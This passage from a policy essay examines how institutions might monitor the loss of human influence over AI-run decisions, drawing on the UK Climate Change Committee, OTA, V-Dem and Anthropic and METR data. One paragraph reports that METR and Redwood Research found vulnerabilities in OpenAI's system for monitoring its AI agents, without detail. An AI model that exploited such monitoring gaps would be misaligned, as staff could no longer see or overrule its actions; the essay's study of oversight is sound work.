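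The following June, the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) found good progress on eight of the 43 recommendations, moderate progress on 13, insufficient progress on 17 and none on four. One was too recent to judge. Four examples show how little the wording of a reply can reveal about what will happen.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Government's reply | What the committee found in 2026 |
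|---|---|---|
| Limit emissions to 535 million tonnes in the Seventh Carbon Budget (2038 to 2042) | It would consider the advice and set a level by June 2026 | The government proposed 535 million tonnes |
| Count international flights and shipping in carbon budgets | It would legislate "at a convenient opportunity" | The government had put the legislation before Parliament |
| Make electricity cheaper | It would set out plans "in due course" | Insufficient progress: some charges came off bills, but electricity still became more expensive relative to gas |
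| Start a full programme to cut emissions from public buildings | It was funding solar panels for schools, hospitals and military sites | No progress: the main grant scheme was ending, with no long-term plan to replace fossil-fuel heating |

The most revealing answer, on public buildings, described real spending on solar panels in detail, but solar panels do not replace gas boilers. A monitor that only checked whether ministers had replied would have missed that mismatch. The committee says it welcomes alternatives to its own policies that would cut emissions by as much, but it complained that in many areas the government had neither followed its advice nor proposed anything else.

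The committee can also criticise the government's reply immediately. When the government answered the 2019 report, the committee's chief executive, Chris Stark, said the same day that the government had "a plan for a plan" (Committee on Climate Change, *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019 Progress Report*, 2019).

Besides scoring recommendations, the committee grades how likely the government's policies are to work. To meet its international pledge for 2030, the UK must cut annual emissions by 157 million tonnes from the level expected without the assessed policies. The committee found credible plans for 44% of that cut and plans with some risks for another 15%. It found no plan for 17%. The committee warned against comparing these percentages with the previous year's, because the government had replaced the plan being assessed. It compared tonnes instead, adjusted for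 revisions to the emissions data, and found an improvement of about 11 million. Ministries will keep rewriting their plans, so a monitor of human influence would need a similarly fixed measure, such as the number of claims staff could decide without software.

### Evidence of the committee's influence

In the best-known study of the committee's influence, *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) collected every mention of the committee in Parliament from 2008 to 2018. All the major parties used its analysis, and its influence grew over the decade. Most politicians supported the committee and used its work to hold the government to account and to argue for more ambitious policies. The researchers found little sign that ministers used the committee merely to justify decisions they had already made. They describe it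 mainly as a "knowledge broker", a trusted source of information, though it sometimes promoted policies of its own.

The same researchers interviewed people who had worked on or with the Act. Interviewees generally thought it had improved how the government made climate policy, with the clearest results in electricity generation. However, many of them had a professional stake in the Act, which may have made them less critical of it.

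Both studies leave it unclear how much the committee changed what governments did. A politician may quote the committee in a debate and then vote as planned, and private advice to officials does not appear in the parliamentary record. British emissions fell substantially over the period, but cheaper wind power and the decline of coal would have cut them somewhat without a committee. The records also end in 2018, when the parties still broadly agreed on climate policy.

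ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* reports that Denmark's climate council was thought to have had little influence because Denmark relied on agreements between political parties, whereas Britain had written targets into law and given an independent body a formal role. This fits the view that the legal framework matters, but one country is weak evidence.

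### Two court defeats for the government

In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's Net Zero Strategy was unlawful. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for the Sixth Carbon Budget, which covers 2033 to 2037. But they had not told the minister who approved the strategy how much each policy would contribute, so he could not properly judge whether the policies would meet the budget. This breached section 13. The published strategy also left out figures Parliament needed to assess it, which breached section 14.

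The government produced a new plan in March 2023, and in May 2024 the court found it unlawful too. The minister had assumed that every policy would work in full, without enough information about the risk that individual policies would fail.

The campaign groups Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and Good Law Project brought both cases. The committee was not a party, and the judges did not need to decide whether its criticisms of the government were correct. It had contributed earlier by recommending the level of the Sixth Carbon Budget, which the government adopted in 2021, and its reports gave the public reason to doubt the government's plans. In June 2023 it found credible plans for only a quarter of the emissions cuts the law required, edie reports.

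A poor grade from the committee is not a breach of the law, however. The court could intervene because the Act obliges ministers to prepare policies that will meet the budgets. If the Act had contained only the duty to respond, the campaigners would have had little basis for a legal challenge, since the government had answered the committee's reports.

The rulings made the government produce a third plan, which it published with its reply in October 2025. Courts can make a minister examine a plan's risks, but they can't ensure that it succeeds. On paper, this plan meets all the carbon budgets up to 2037, partly by counting on machines and power stations that remove carbon dioxide from the air or capture it. The Climate Change Committee judged that 94% of those removals for 2033 to 2037 had significant risks or insufficient plans.

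### Political attacks on climate committees

Only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008, and a Conservative government later raised its target to net zero. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next general election. Ward (2025) describes and criticises the promise in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*.

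The party has since hardened this pledge. On November 27, 2026, Badenoch announced that all Conservative candidates, including sitting MPs, would have to sign a commitment to it, according to Self (2026), in *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign 'covenant' on leaving ECHR*. The Conservative Party's *Candidates Covenant* binds them to support repeal of the Act, along with the 2050 target and the carbon budgets. It argues that the UK cannot reach net zero without a significant fall in living standards or an unsustainable burden on public finances, and that loosening individual budgets would not be enough. Since the committee and the duty to respond exist only under the Act, repeal would presumably end them unless Parliament replaced them.

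The system is still working for now. Parliament approved the Seventh Carbon Budget in June 2026, and in September MPs questioned the Climate Change Committee's chief executive about its latest report, according to the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026). But the cross-party consensus that protected the system "has broken down", according to the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Zero sum game* (2026), which attributes the change to a surge in gas prices and the cost of living.

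A government can weaken a climate commission without abolishing it, as in New Zealand. The country's Climate Change Commission, set up in 2019 on the British model, publishes a yearly monitoring report that the minister must answer within three months. In October 2025 the government decided to lower the 2050 target for cutting methane from 24–47% to 14–24%, although the commission had advised tightening it. The next month the government announced that the commission would no longer advise on emissions reduction plans, which set out the policies for meeting each emissions budget. The commission would then be able to comment on the government's policies only after ministers had chosen them.

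A change like New Zealand's is harder for voters to notice than the repeal of a whole act, so a monitor's founding law should list its tasks individually. A government that wanted to remove a task would then at least have to ask parliament.

### An equivalent for AI

Suppose Parliament created a committee on human influence with a similar yearly cycle. Its report could have five parts.

1. Figures for the ten public services that make the most important decisions about people, such as benefits and visas. They would show how many decisions took effect before an official looked at the case, how often officials changed what the software proposed, and how many cases staff could decide without it.
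2. Similar figures for a few private decisions, such as mortgages and hiring, drawn from financial regulators' data and a compulsory business survey.
3. A comparison of each ministry's results with what it had predicted.
4. Grades for ministries' plans to keep or restore human decision making, from credible to insufficient.
5. Numbered recommendations, each with a deadline and addressed to one minister or regulator, and scores for the previous year's recommendations.

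The minister in charge of each service should answer for it. A technology minister could write a reply about benefit claims but could not change how benefits offices work. For private lenders, the financial regulator should answer, because it can question the banks.

The timetable could follow the Climate Change Act, with some changes to make evasive answers harder.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
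| June 30 | The committee publishes its report |
| October 15 | Ministers and regulators accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation, with reasons, and give a date for any action |
| November 15 | The committee publishes its view of whether each answer addresses the recommendation |
| December 15 | MPs question the ministers who gave the weakest answers |
| The following June 30 | The committee scores what happened |

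An extension should need a vote in Parliament, so that a minister could not delay an awkward answer until interest had faded.

In the earlier housing benefit example, officials needed a manager's approval to change the software's refusals, and they changed far fewer than independent assessors would have. The committee might recommend that, by January, officials be able to change a refusal without approval. The minister could reply that staff already have "full discretion", which would fail to address the approval rule, just as the earlier reply about solar panels failed to address heating. By November the committee would have pointed out that the rule was still in force. The next summer it would repeat the assessors' test to see whether officials had begun to correct more of the software's mistakes.

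Unlike the climate committee, an AI committee would need a legal right to see ministries' decision logs. Even with that access, its first few reports would probably be patchy.

### Whether the duty needs a legal target

An AI committee would also begin without a legal target for human influence, and ministers might not then take their duty to respond seriously. The Climate Change Committee's reports on adaptation (preparations for floods, heat and other effects of climate change) offer a partial test. Part 4 of the Climate Change Act sets no numerical target for adaptation, and the committee judges progress against the objectives in the government's own programme.

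The results support the sceptics. In 2025 the committee found that the "vast majority" of the government's adaptation plans had made virtually no progress in two years, according to techUK's *Government responds to the Climate Change Committee's 2025 report on climate adaptation* (2025). The UK Government (2025) then answered each of the 59 recommendations, as the law required. In October 2024 the High Court had rejected a challenge to the adaptation programme by Friends of the Earth and two people at risk from climate change. The judge disagreed with their argument that the Act required more specific objectives. Friends of the Earth had won both cases about emissions, where the law set a numerical target.

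The UK pledged under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by 68% from 1990 levels by 2030, but the Climate Change Act does not oblige ministers to keep that pledge. The October 2025 plan meets the carbon budgets, which are law, but would cut emissions by only 65% by 2030. The pledge's weaker legal status may explain some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it, because the pledge is also a harder goal than the budgets for the same years.

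The argument for a duty to respond is that giving a bad answer in public hurts ministers politically, even if no court can punish them for it. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the committee had influenced debates about spending on flood defences, a subject with no carbon budget. MPs and journalists can also quote a written reply a year later if the promised plan has not appeared. The political damage is often small, however, because it depends on voters caring about the subject.

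A legal target does not guarantee action either. A year after the committee made its 2025 recommendations on emissions, the government had made little or no progress on about half of them. A target can also help a minister defend an unpopular decision. Evans (2026), in *UK climate minister Katie White*, reports that when the government approved the Jackdaw gas field in the North Sea, the climate minister called the decision "fully in line" with carbon budgets. A demanding target also attracts opponents. The Conservatives want to repeal the Act because of its net-zero target, and a committee that only published figures and received replies might have provoked less hostility.

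A duty to respond is worth having for AI even though, as sceptics rightly say, it cannot force a reluctant government to change course. Nobody yet knows what a sensible target would be, and the yearly reports and replies would help to identify one. Parliament could begin with the duty alone and, after three or four years of figures, set a legal minimum for a single service. For example, it could require that benefits staff always be able to decide a quarter of normal claims without software.

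## Academic and non-profit monitors

Universities, non-profit groups and AI companies publish much of what the public knows about AI. Ministers cannot dismiss their researchers or rewrite their questions, and a small team can start a new series within months. But these monitors have no legal right to anyone's data, and no government has to answer them.

### What the existing monitors track

Stanford's AI Index, published almost every year since 2017, gathers other people's figures on research, investment, public opinion and incidents. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, compiles databases of AI models and the computing power used to train them. The AI Index has drawn on Epoch's list of notable models. Lists like this can show which companies control AI development, but not how many decisions people have handed to AI.

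METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is best known for estimating how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This too measures capability, but some of METR's work in 2026 bears more directly on human influence. With Redwood Research, another non-profit, it spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Staff need this kind of monitoring because they can't overrule an agent if they can't see what it is doing. The testers found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a summary of the results.

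The volunteer dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* is the only monitor devoted entirely to gradual disempowerment. It aims to collect metrics on AI's influence over "important societal functions" in the economy, culture and society, alongside related news. That is the right mandate, but the dashboard can show only what others have measured, and few organisations publish how often their staff reject an AI system's advice. Volunteers may also lose interest long before a ten-year trend becomes visible.

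### Anthropic's data on its own product

By contrast, the Anthropic Economic Index has plenty of data but a narrow scope. Anthropic publishes it to show how people use Claude. Earlier editions used samples from a single week. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and used automated classifiers to label each one by features such as its purpose and what it produced.

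The classifiers also sort conversations into "automated" and "augmented" use. In automated use, the user hands over a task with little or no further input ("translate this document") or asks for a result and then for changes ("make it more casual"). In augmented use, the user learns something, works through a task with Claude or gets feedback on their own work.

In the September 2025 edition, about 49% of Claude.ai conversations were automated and about 47% were augmented. Anthropic reported that by November the automated share had fallen to 45%, against 52% for augmented use, and noted that it had changed the product in the same period. The augmented share reached 53% in February 2026, the latest overall figure, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, automated use was still dominant in Anthropic's January 2026 report. PPC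 Land says that automation in this business data fell sharply by February, but attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows were classified.

These shares are a poor guide to who makes the decisions. Translating a document counts as automated, although the original text determines almost all of the translation's content. Someone who builds a website with Claude over twenty messages may count as an augmented user, even though Claude chooses the layout, the code and most of the wording.

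Anthropic's separate autonomy score, which rates how much Claude decides for itself from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), is more useful. Translations and calculations score low, while websites, games and presentations score high. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in its chat and office products for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average gap was 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it came from people delegating more of the same task. The median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

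A shift between products could therefore reduce human influence without changing either product's figures. Suppose people do 80 of every 100 tasks in chat, where 45% are automated, and the other 20 in an agent, where 80% are automated. Overall, 52% of tasks are automated. If people later split their tasks evenly between the two products and each product's rate stays the same, the overall share rises to 62.5%. A monitor that followed only Claude.ai would miss this increase.

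Claude's users are also unlike the general population. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their conversations. About 30% worked in computing and mathematics, which account for 4% of US jobs, and only 12% of the linked sample were women. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects, and they reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic points out that people can lose skills while believing they are learning.

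Transcripts do not show what happens after a conversation ends. If a council officer asks Claude to assess a housing claim, the transcript does not show whether the officer followed the answer, and someone whose claim the officer rejects never appears in the data. A council that found Claude too cautious might also move its most automated work to a competitor, whose customers the index does not cover.

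Anthropic's economists have filled part of this gap by studying workplaces. *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring, which a count of layoffs would miss. They also said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Few firms use AI this heavily, but any monitor could measure the hours needed to read what agents produce to tell when human review has become impossible in practice.

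### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Outside monitors can see more if a company gives them access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators would instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

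METR's first major assessment under this arrangement concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's own list of the evidence, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes measures from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

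Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 times or three times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
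|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. The second finding matters more for human influence than the speed does. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more. People who choose among more experiments have gained influence over their research, unless they start letting the model choose. METR's published figures do not separate these two cases.

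The public cannot check much of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

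Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could help rivals speed up theirs, adding to the risk that METR was assessing. But the most informative evidence about acceleration will nearly always be evidence that could help a competitor, and Anthropic alone decided what to redact. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report. That would let someone outside the company see whether the redactions were justified, without giving the details to its rivals.

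Even with the redactions, the public learned more about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same report the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR argued that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

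When a monitor needs a company's consent for access, the company still decides what the monitor can examine. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR could not insist on the check, whereas the EU AI Office can demand access to a model by law. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, its access depends on Anthropic's permission, and some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR itself disclosed those ties, and also that a member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

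Gyges is right about authority but overstates evaluators' lack of independence. METR (2026) had already said that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion, a criticism that a captured evaluator would be unlikely to make. Evaluators do still face pressure. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and outsiders cannot tell which criticisms an evaluator has softened for that reason.

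### How V-Dem measures democracy

No log or transcript fully records who has influence over a country's decisions. Political scientists face the same difficulty in measuring democracy. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has worked on it for more than a decade. It collects facts such as election dates, as well as judgements from thousands of experts on particular countries.

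V-Dem measures democracy through narrow questions with predefined answers. One question is how often the government complies with important high court decisions it disagrees with, on a scale from 0 (never) through 2 (about half the time) to 4 (always). The project aims to have at least five experts answer each such question for each country and year.

Experts differ in how strict they are, so a simple average would be misleading. V-Dem instead uses a statistical model that estimates the true level in each country together with each expert's standards and reliability. In simplified form, the probability that an expert gives a rating of *k* or lower is

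P(rating ≤ *k*) = Φ(τₖ − β*z*)

Here *z* is the country's true level, τₖ is the expert's personal cut-off between *k* and the next rating, and β is the expert's reliability. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose two experts, both with a reliability of 1, rate a country whose *z* is 0.5. If the cut-off between 2 and 3 is 0 for the lenient expert and 1 for the strict one, the lenient expert has a 69% chance of giving at least a 3, compared with 31% for the strict one.

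The model can estimate these cut-offs because some experts rate more than one country and many also rate the same vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. If one expert consistently scores the vignettes lower than others do, the model treats that expert as strict. An expert with a reliability near zero has little effect on the result. V-Dem publishes an uncertainty range for each estimate, which tends to be wider where experts disagree or are few.

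### The dispute over biased experts

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that expert ratings may exaggerate the recent worldwide decline of democracy. They looked at more objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. The ratings and the indicators may differ because experts had become more pessimistic, perhaps because they kept reading that democracy was in trouble. Another possible explanation, which Little and Meng could not rule out, is that leaders had turned to subtler methods that only expert judgement can detect.

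Carl Henrik Knutsen and other researchers connected with V-Dem replied that they found little evidence of experts becoming harsher over time. They also argued that objective indicators miss much of what matters. For example, if a ruling party loses an election after years of intimidating journalists, a count of defeats would include the loss but not the intimidation.

V-Dem's researchers have the stronger argument when they say that counting elections is too narrow a measure. But Little and Meng identified a weakness that adding experts would not fix. V-Dem's model can correct for one strict expert by comparing them with more lenient ones, but if all the experts become stricter in the same year, the change can look like a real decline. A measure of human influence would be especially vulnerable to this problem because one alarming story about AI agents could affect every expert at once.

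### Expert ratings of human influence

A similar panel could rate human influence where nobody publishes decision logs. It might be asked, "When caseworkers in the main benefits agency disagree with its software, how often can they change the outcome?" The answers would range from never to always, like those on court rulings. Suitable experts would include benefits lawyers, tribunal judges, union representatives and former caseworkers, but not the software's suppliers. A trial in ten countries, with five experts in each answering ten questions, would produce 500 ratings a year.

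Vignettes would help to detect whether experts had all become stricter or more lenient, provided that the same experts rated the same vignettes every year. One vignette could describe an imaginary agency where officials can change a refusal only with a manager's approval, which takes two days. Suppose the experts' average rating falls from 3.0 to 2.6 over two years for the imaginary agency, and from 2.8 to 2.2 for a real one. The imaginary agency has not changed, so about 0.4 of the real agency's 0.6-point fall probably reflects stricter rating, and only the other 0.2 reflects an actual loss of human influence.

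Researchers should also compare the experts' ratings with an auditor's counts wherever an auditor has examined human review. If experts say that officials can "usually" change a refusal, but an audit finds that officials change far fewer refusals than independent assessors would, interviews could establish whether the experts are wrong or the officials are not using a power they have.

Expert rating would work badly for private lenders and employers. Outsiders seldom know how a bank's loan software operates, and five experts who have all read the same newspaper article amount to one source. Because their ratings would agree, the model that combines them could report a misleadingly narrow range of uncertainty.

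### Who pays, and for how long

Independence from ministers has limits, because governments fund much university research and can cut that funding. Philanthropic donors can change their priorities, and taking money from AI companies is awkward for anyone who monitors them. Epoch AI faced this difficulty with FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI paid for the set and had access to most of the problems, but many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this. In January 2025, Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open.

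METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, which protects its independence better than a paid arrangement would. But it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and METR says several other companies have given it similar help. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators bar them from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. The criteria would be stronger if they also protected an evaluator's access after it published unwelcome findings.

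AI companies also fund academic economists. Anthropic funds outside research as well as publishing its own, according to its *Economics* page. Such grants can pay for good work, but a researcher who wants another grant has a reason to choose questions the company likes. The AI Index has a milder version of this problem because its steering committee has included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

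Short grants may harm monitoring more than biased ones. A 12-month project, like those the AI Security Institute funds, is too short to show whether answers are changing. A university team would need to repeat the same questions for perhaps ten years, but journals and funders tend to prefer new findings to repeats of old ones. V-Dem has lasted by drawing on many funders, including research councils and foundations, so losing one need not end its data series.

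## One observatory or many monitors

No institution regularly measures how much influence people keep over AI-run systems, though several hold part of the evidence. A government could create a new observatory, expand the duties of existing agencies, or set up a small office to combine their findings. The best choice depends on what the existing institutions lack.

### How the monitors compare

The table rates each body only for this job, so a low rating does not mean the body does its own work badly. A "wide" mandate would let a body look for lost human influence in most of the economy and government. The last two rows are models from other fields.

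| Monitor | Independence | Mandate | Data powers | Link to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical offices | Medium: professional standards, but governments have fired and prosecuted statisticians | Wide: can survey most of the economy | Strong: can make some surveys compulsory | Weak: nobody has to respond |
| UK AI Security Institute | Weak: part of a ministry that promotes AI | Medium: tracks AI use, but mainly for serious dangers | Weak: companies cooperate voluntarily | Weak: advises ministers privately |
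| US centre for AI standards (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | Weak: the administration stopped it publishing assessments | Narrow: mostly national security | Weak: companies cooperate voluntarily | Weak: nobody has to act |
| EU AI Office and scientific panel | Medium: panel members may not work for AI companies, but the Commission appoints them | Narrow: mainly the makers of AI models | Strong: can demand documents and impose fines | Medium: can order changes, but need not explain closing an alert |
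| OECD | Medium: member governments set the programme | Medium: covers all AI policy, but counts only harms and hazards | Weak: relies on news and volunteers | Weak: peer pressure |
| UN scientific panel | Medium: no government approves its findings, but its funding is insecure | Wide: all non-military AI | Weak: reviews existing research | Weak: nobody has to reply |
| IMF, ILO and World Bank | Medium: governments own or govern them | Medium: the economy and jobs | Medium: IMF members must supply data, but not on single firms | Medium: the IMF reviews each member, but its advice binds only borrowers |
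| Financial authorities | Medium: fees fund UK regulators, which must also support growth | Narrow: finance only | Strong: can order licensed firms to answer | Strong: "comply or explain", and some binding orders |
| Public auditors | Strong: long terms and control over their reports | Medium: public money only | Strong: can read ministries' files, though some US agencies have refused | Medium: parliaments follow up recommendations |
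| Academic and non-profit monitors | Medium: free of ministers, but not of funders | Wide: choose their own questions | Weak: companies decide what to share | Weak: nobody has to respond |
| *Fiscal councils* | Medium: Hungary's lost its staff | Narrow: budgets | Medium: most have a legal right to data | Medium: governments can ignore them, but investors may not |
| *UK Climate Change Committee* | Medium: ministers appoint and fund it | Narrow: climate | Weak: relies on published emissions figures | Strong: ministers must respond every year |

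The ratings suggest that bodies able to compel data have narrow mandates, while those with wide mandates depend on what others publish or volunteer. The EU AI Office and financial regulators have strong powers over a small part of the problem, whereas the UN panel and universities can study almost any part of it but cannot demand decision logs. This may be largely because parliaments usually grant intrusive powers for a stated purpose.

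Statistical offices are the main exception, because they can survey most of the economy and compel some of the answers. Parliaments probably allow this because the offices publish only totals and cannot use a firm's answers against it. A country may therefore not need new powers to start measuring human influence in private firms, since its statistical office could add questions about it to a compulsory survey. Another institution would still have to examine the government and make ministers respond.

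### A quiet change over three years

Suppose an EU country has its own equivalents of the national bodies in the table. In 2027, officials at its welfare agency decide all 600,000 benefit claims, and loan officers at its five largest banks decide all 400,000 loan applications. AI systems from three suppliers then make 30% of these decisions in 2028, 60% in 2029 and 90% in 2030. The number of cases decided by people falls from a million in 2027 to 100,000 in 2030. The systems are accurate, the staff they replace retire or change jobs, and nobody complains to a newspaper.

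| Institution | When it would notice | From what data | Who would have to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authority under the EU AI Act | 2028, as a plan | Assessments of effects on fundamental rights | Nobody, unless the authority suspected a breach |
| Financial supervisor | 2029 | A survey of AI agents | The banks, if the supervisor asked |
| Public auditor | 2031 | The welfare agency's accounts, then its decision logs | The welfare agency and its minister |
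| University panel of experts | 2030, for benefits only | Ratings by benefits lawyers and former caseworkers | Nobody |
| UN panel | After 2031 | Published research that draws on the audit | Nobody |
| Statistical office | It would not | A survey of AI use, to which all five banks already said yes in 2027 | Nobody |
| Fiscal council | It would see only the savings | The welfare agency's budget | Nobody |
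| AI security institute | It would not | Downloads of public AI tools, which leave out in-house systems | Nobody |
| EU AI Office | It would not | Information about models, none of which is responsible for the whole change | Nobody |
| OECD incident monitor | It would not | News reports | Nobody |
| IMF | It would not | Bank and budget figures, which look healthy | Nobody |

The national authority would be the first to hear about the welfare agency's new system, through the agency's assessment of it. But the assessment would describe only the agency's plans, and the authority might never compare them with what happened.

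The financial supervisor would have the best early evidence if it asked banks how much freedom their AI agents had, as Britain's has done. It could then order the banks to supply exact figures, but it would have little reason to while few borrowers were defaulting.

The auditor would get a hint in 2029, when the agency's 2028 accounts showed lower staff costs and higher software costs. GAO's review of AI at the US tax agency took 23 months, so a similar audit begun in mid-2029 would be published in mid-2031. It would give the first public count of who decided benefit claims, but by then officials would already have stopped deciding nine-tenths of them. Nobody would have published the equivalent figure for the banks.

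### A dedicated observatory

A new observatory could follow the change through both the welfare agency and the banks. The closest precedent is the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995. Members of Congress wanted technical advice that did not come from the president's departments, the main reason for its creation according to Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*

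OTA mostly answered requests from the chairs of congressional committees. Its staff consulted panels of experts and interested groups who disagreed with one another, and its reports set out options without recommending one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) counts about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. On paper, the office had a wide mandate and strong powers to collect data. Federal agencies had to give it information, and its board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, could subpoena testimony and documents. But OTA was more an adviser than a monitor, because it wrote separate studies and did not repeat the same measurement every year.

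This expertise cost $21.3 million in OTA's last full year, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143, and the office also hired many contractors. Senator Charles Grassley told colleagues in 1995 that 58% of OTA's staff had PhDs, compared with 4% at GAO (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). An observatory that ran its own surveys would probably cost more.

OTA took years to build trust. By 1977 its first director had resigned, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. The board responded by giving up its role in hiring staff and choosing advisory panels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused. The refusal showed its independence, but some conservatives considered the paper biased and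 held it against the office for years.

When a new Republican majority set out to shrink the government in 1995, it cut OTA's funding to zero. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the office's budget, praised its work but said other agencies did "the same thing". Critics also complained that reports arrived too late, since some took 18 months or more.

The argument about duplication looks weak in hindsight. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002, and it had completed only 16 by April 2020. Hostility from conservatives was real but does not fully explain the closure either, because Grassley was a Republican, as was Amo Houghton, whose *In Memoriam* (1995) praised the office's "objective, thorough analysis." The Federation of American Scientists argues that too few members of Congress ever used OTA, so too few had a reason to defend it. The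 Federation wants a new office, so it may prefer to blame a problem that better design could fix. But its account fits how easily Congress closed an office that cost less than 1% of the congressional budget.

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA. On paper, the office still has a board, a director and subpoena powers, but it has had no money since early 1996. Fixed terms and strong powers would not protect an observatory from losing its funding the same way, so its founders would need to secure funding for several years at a time.

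Supporters have tried to revive OTA ever since. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for it, but the final budget left the money out. Bills to reopen it failed in three successive Congresses, and their House co-sponsors fell from 51 to 31 to 11. On October 29, 2026, four Democrats and a Republican introduced a new bill, according to Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, but that the bill specifies no funding. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January.

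A two-week deadline would address the old complaint about slowness, but staff busy with urgent questions might never build a ten-year series. The bill would also let the office bring in current expertise by borrowing scientists from universities and industry for up to a year, though a monitor of AI companies could not safely rely on people who would soon return to those companies.

An observatory would have an advantage over OTA because it would publish a report on a fixed date each year, whether or not anyone requested one. Voters and journalists could also find it easily. But that prominence would make it an easy target, since a hostile majority could end the whole effort by cutting one budget line.

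### More work for existing agencies

Adding questions to existing surveys, inspections and audits would be cheaper than setting up an observatory. Existing agencies also have expertise that an observatory would take years to acquire, since a bank supervisor understands lending and an auditor knows how a ministry keeps its records. But the agencies would publish their findings on different dates and use different definitions, so few people would notice if the same change were happening in benefits offices and banks.

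When oversight is split among agencies, some uses of AI can go unmonitored. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness pointed out that education regulators have no explicit remit over technology in schools. If software began deciding which pupils received extra help, perhaps no regulator would consider itself responsible for counting those decisions.

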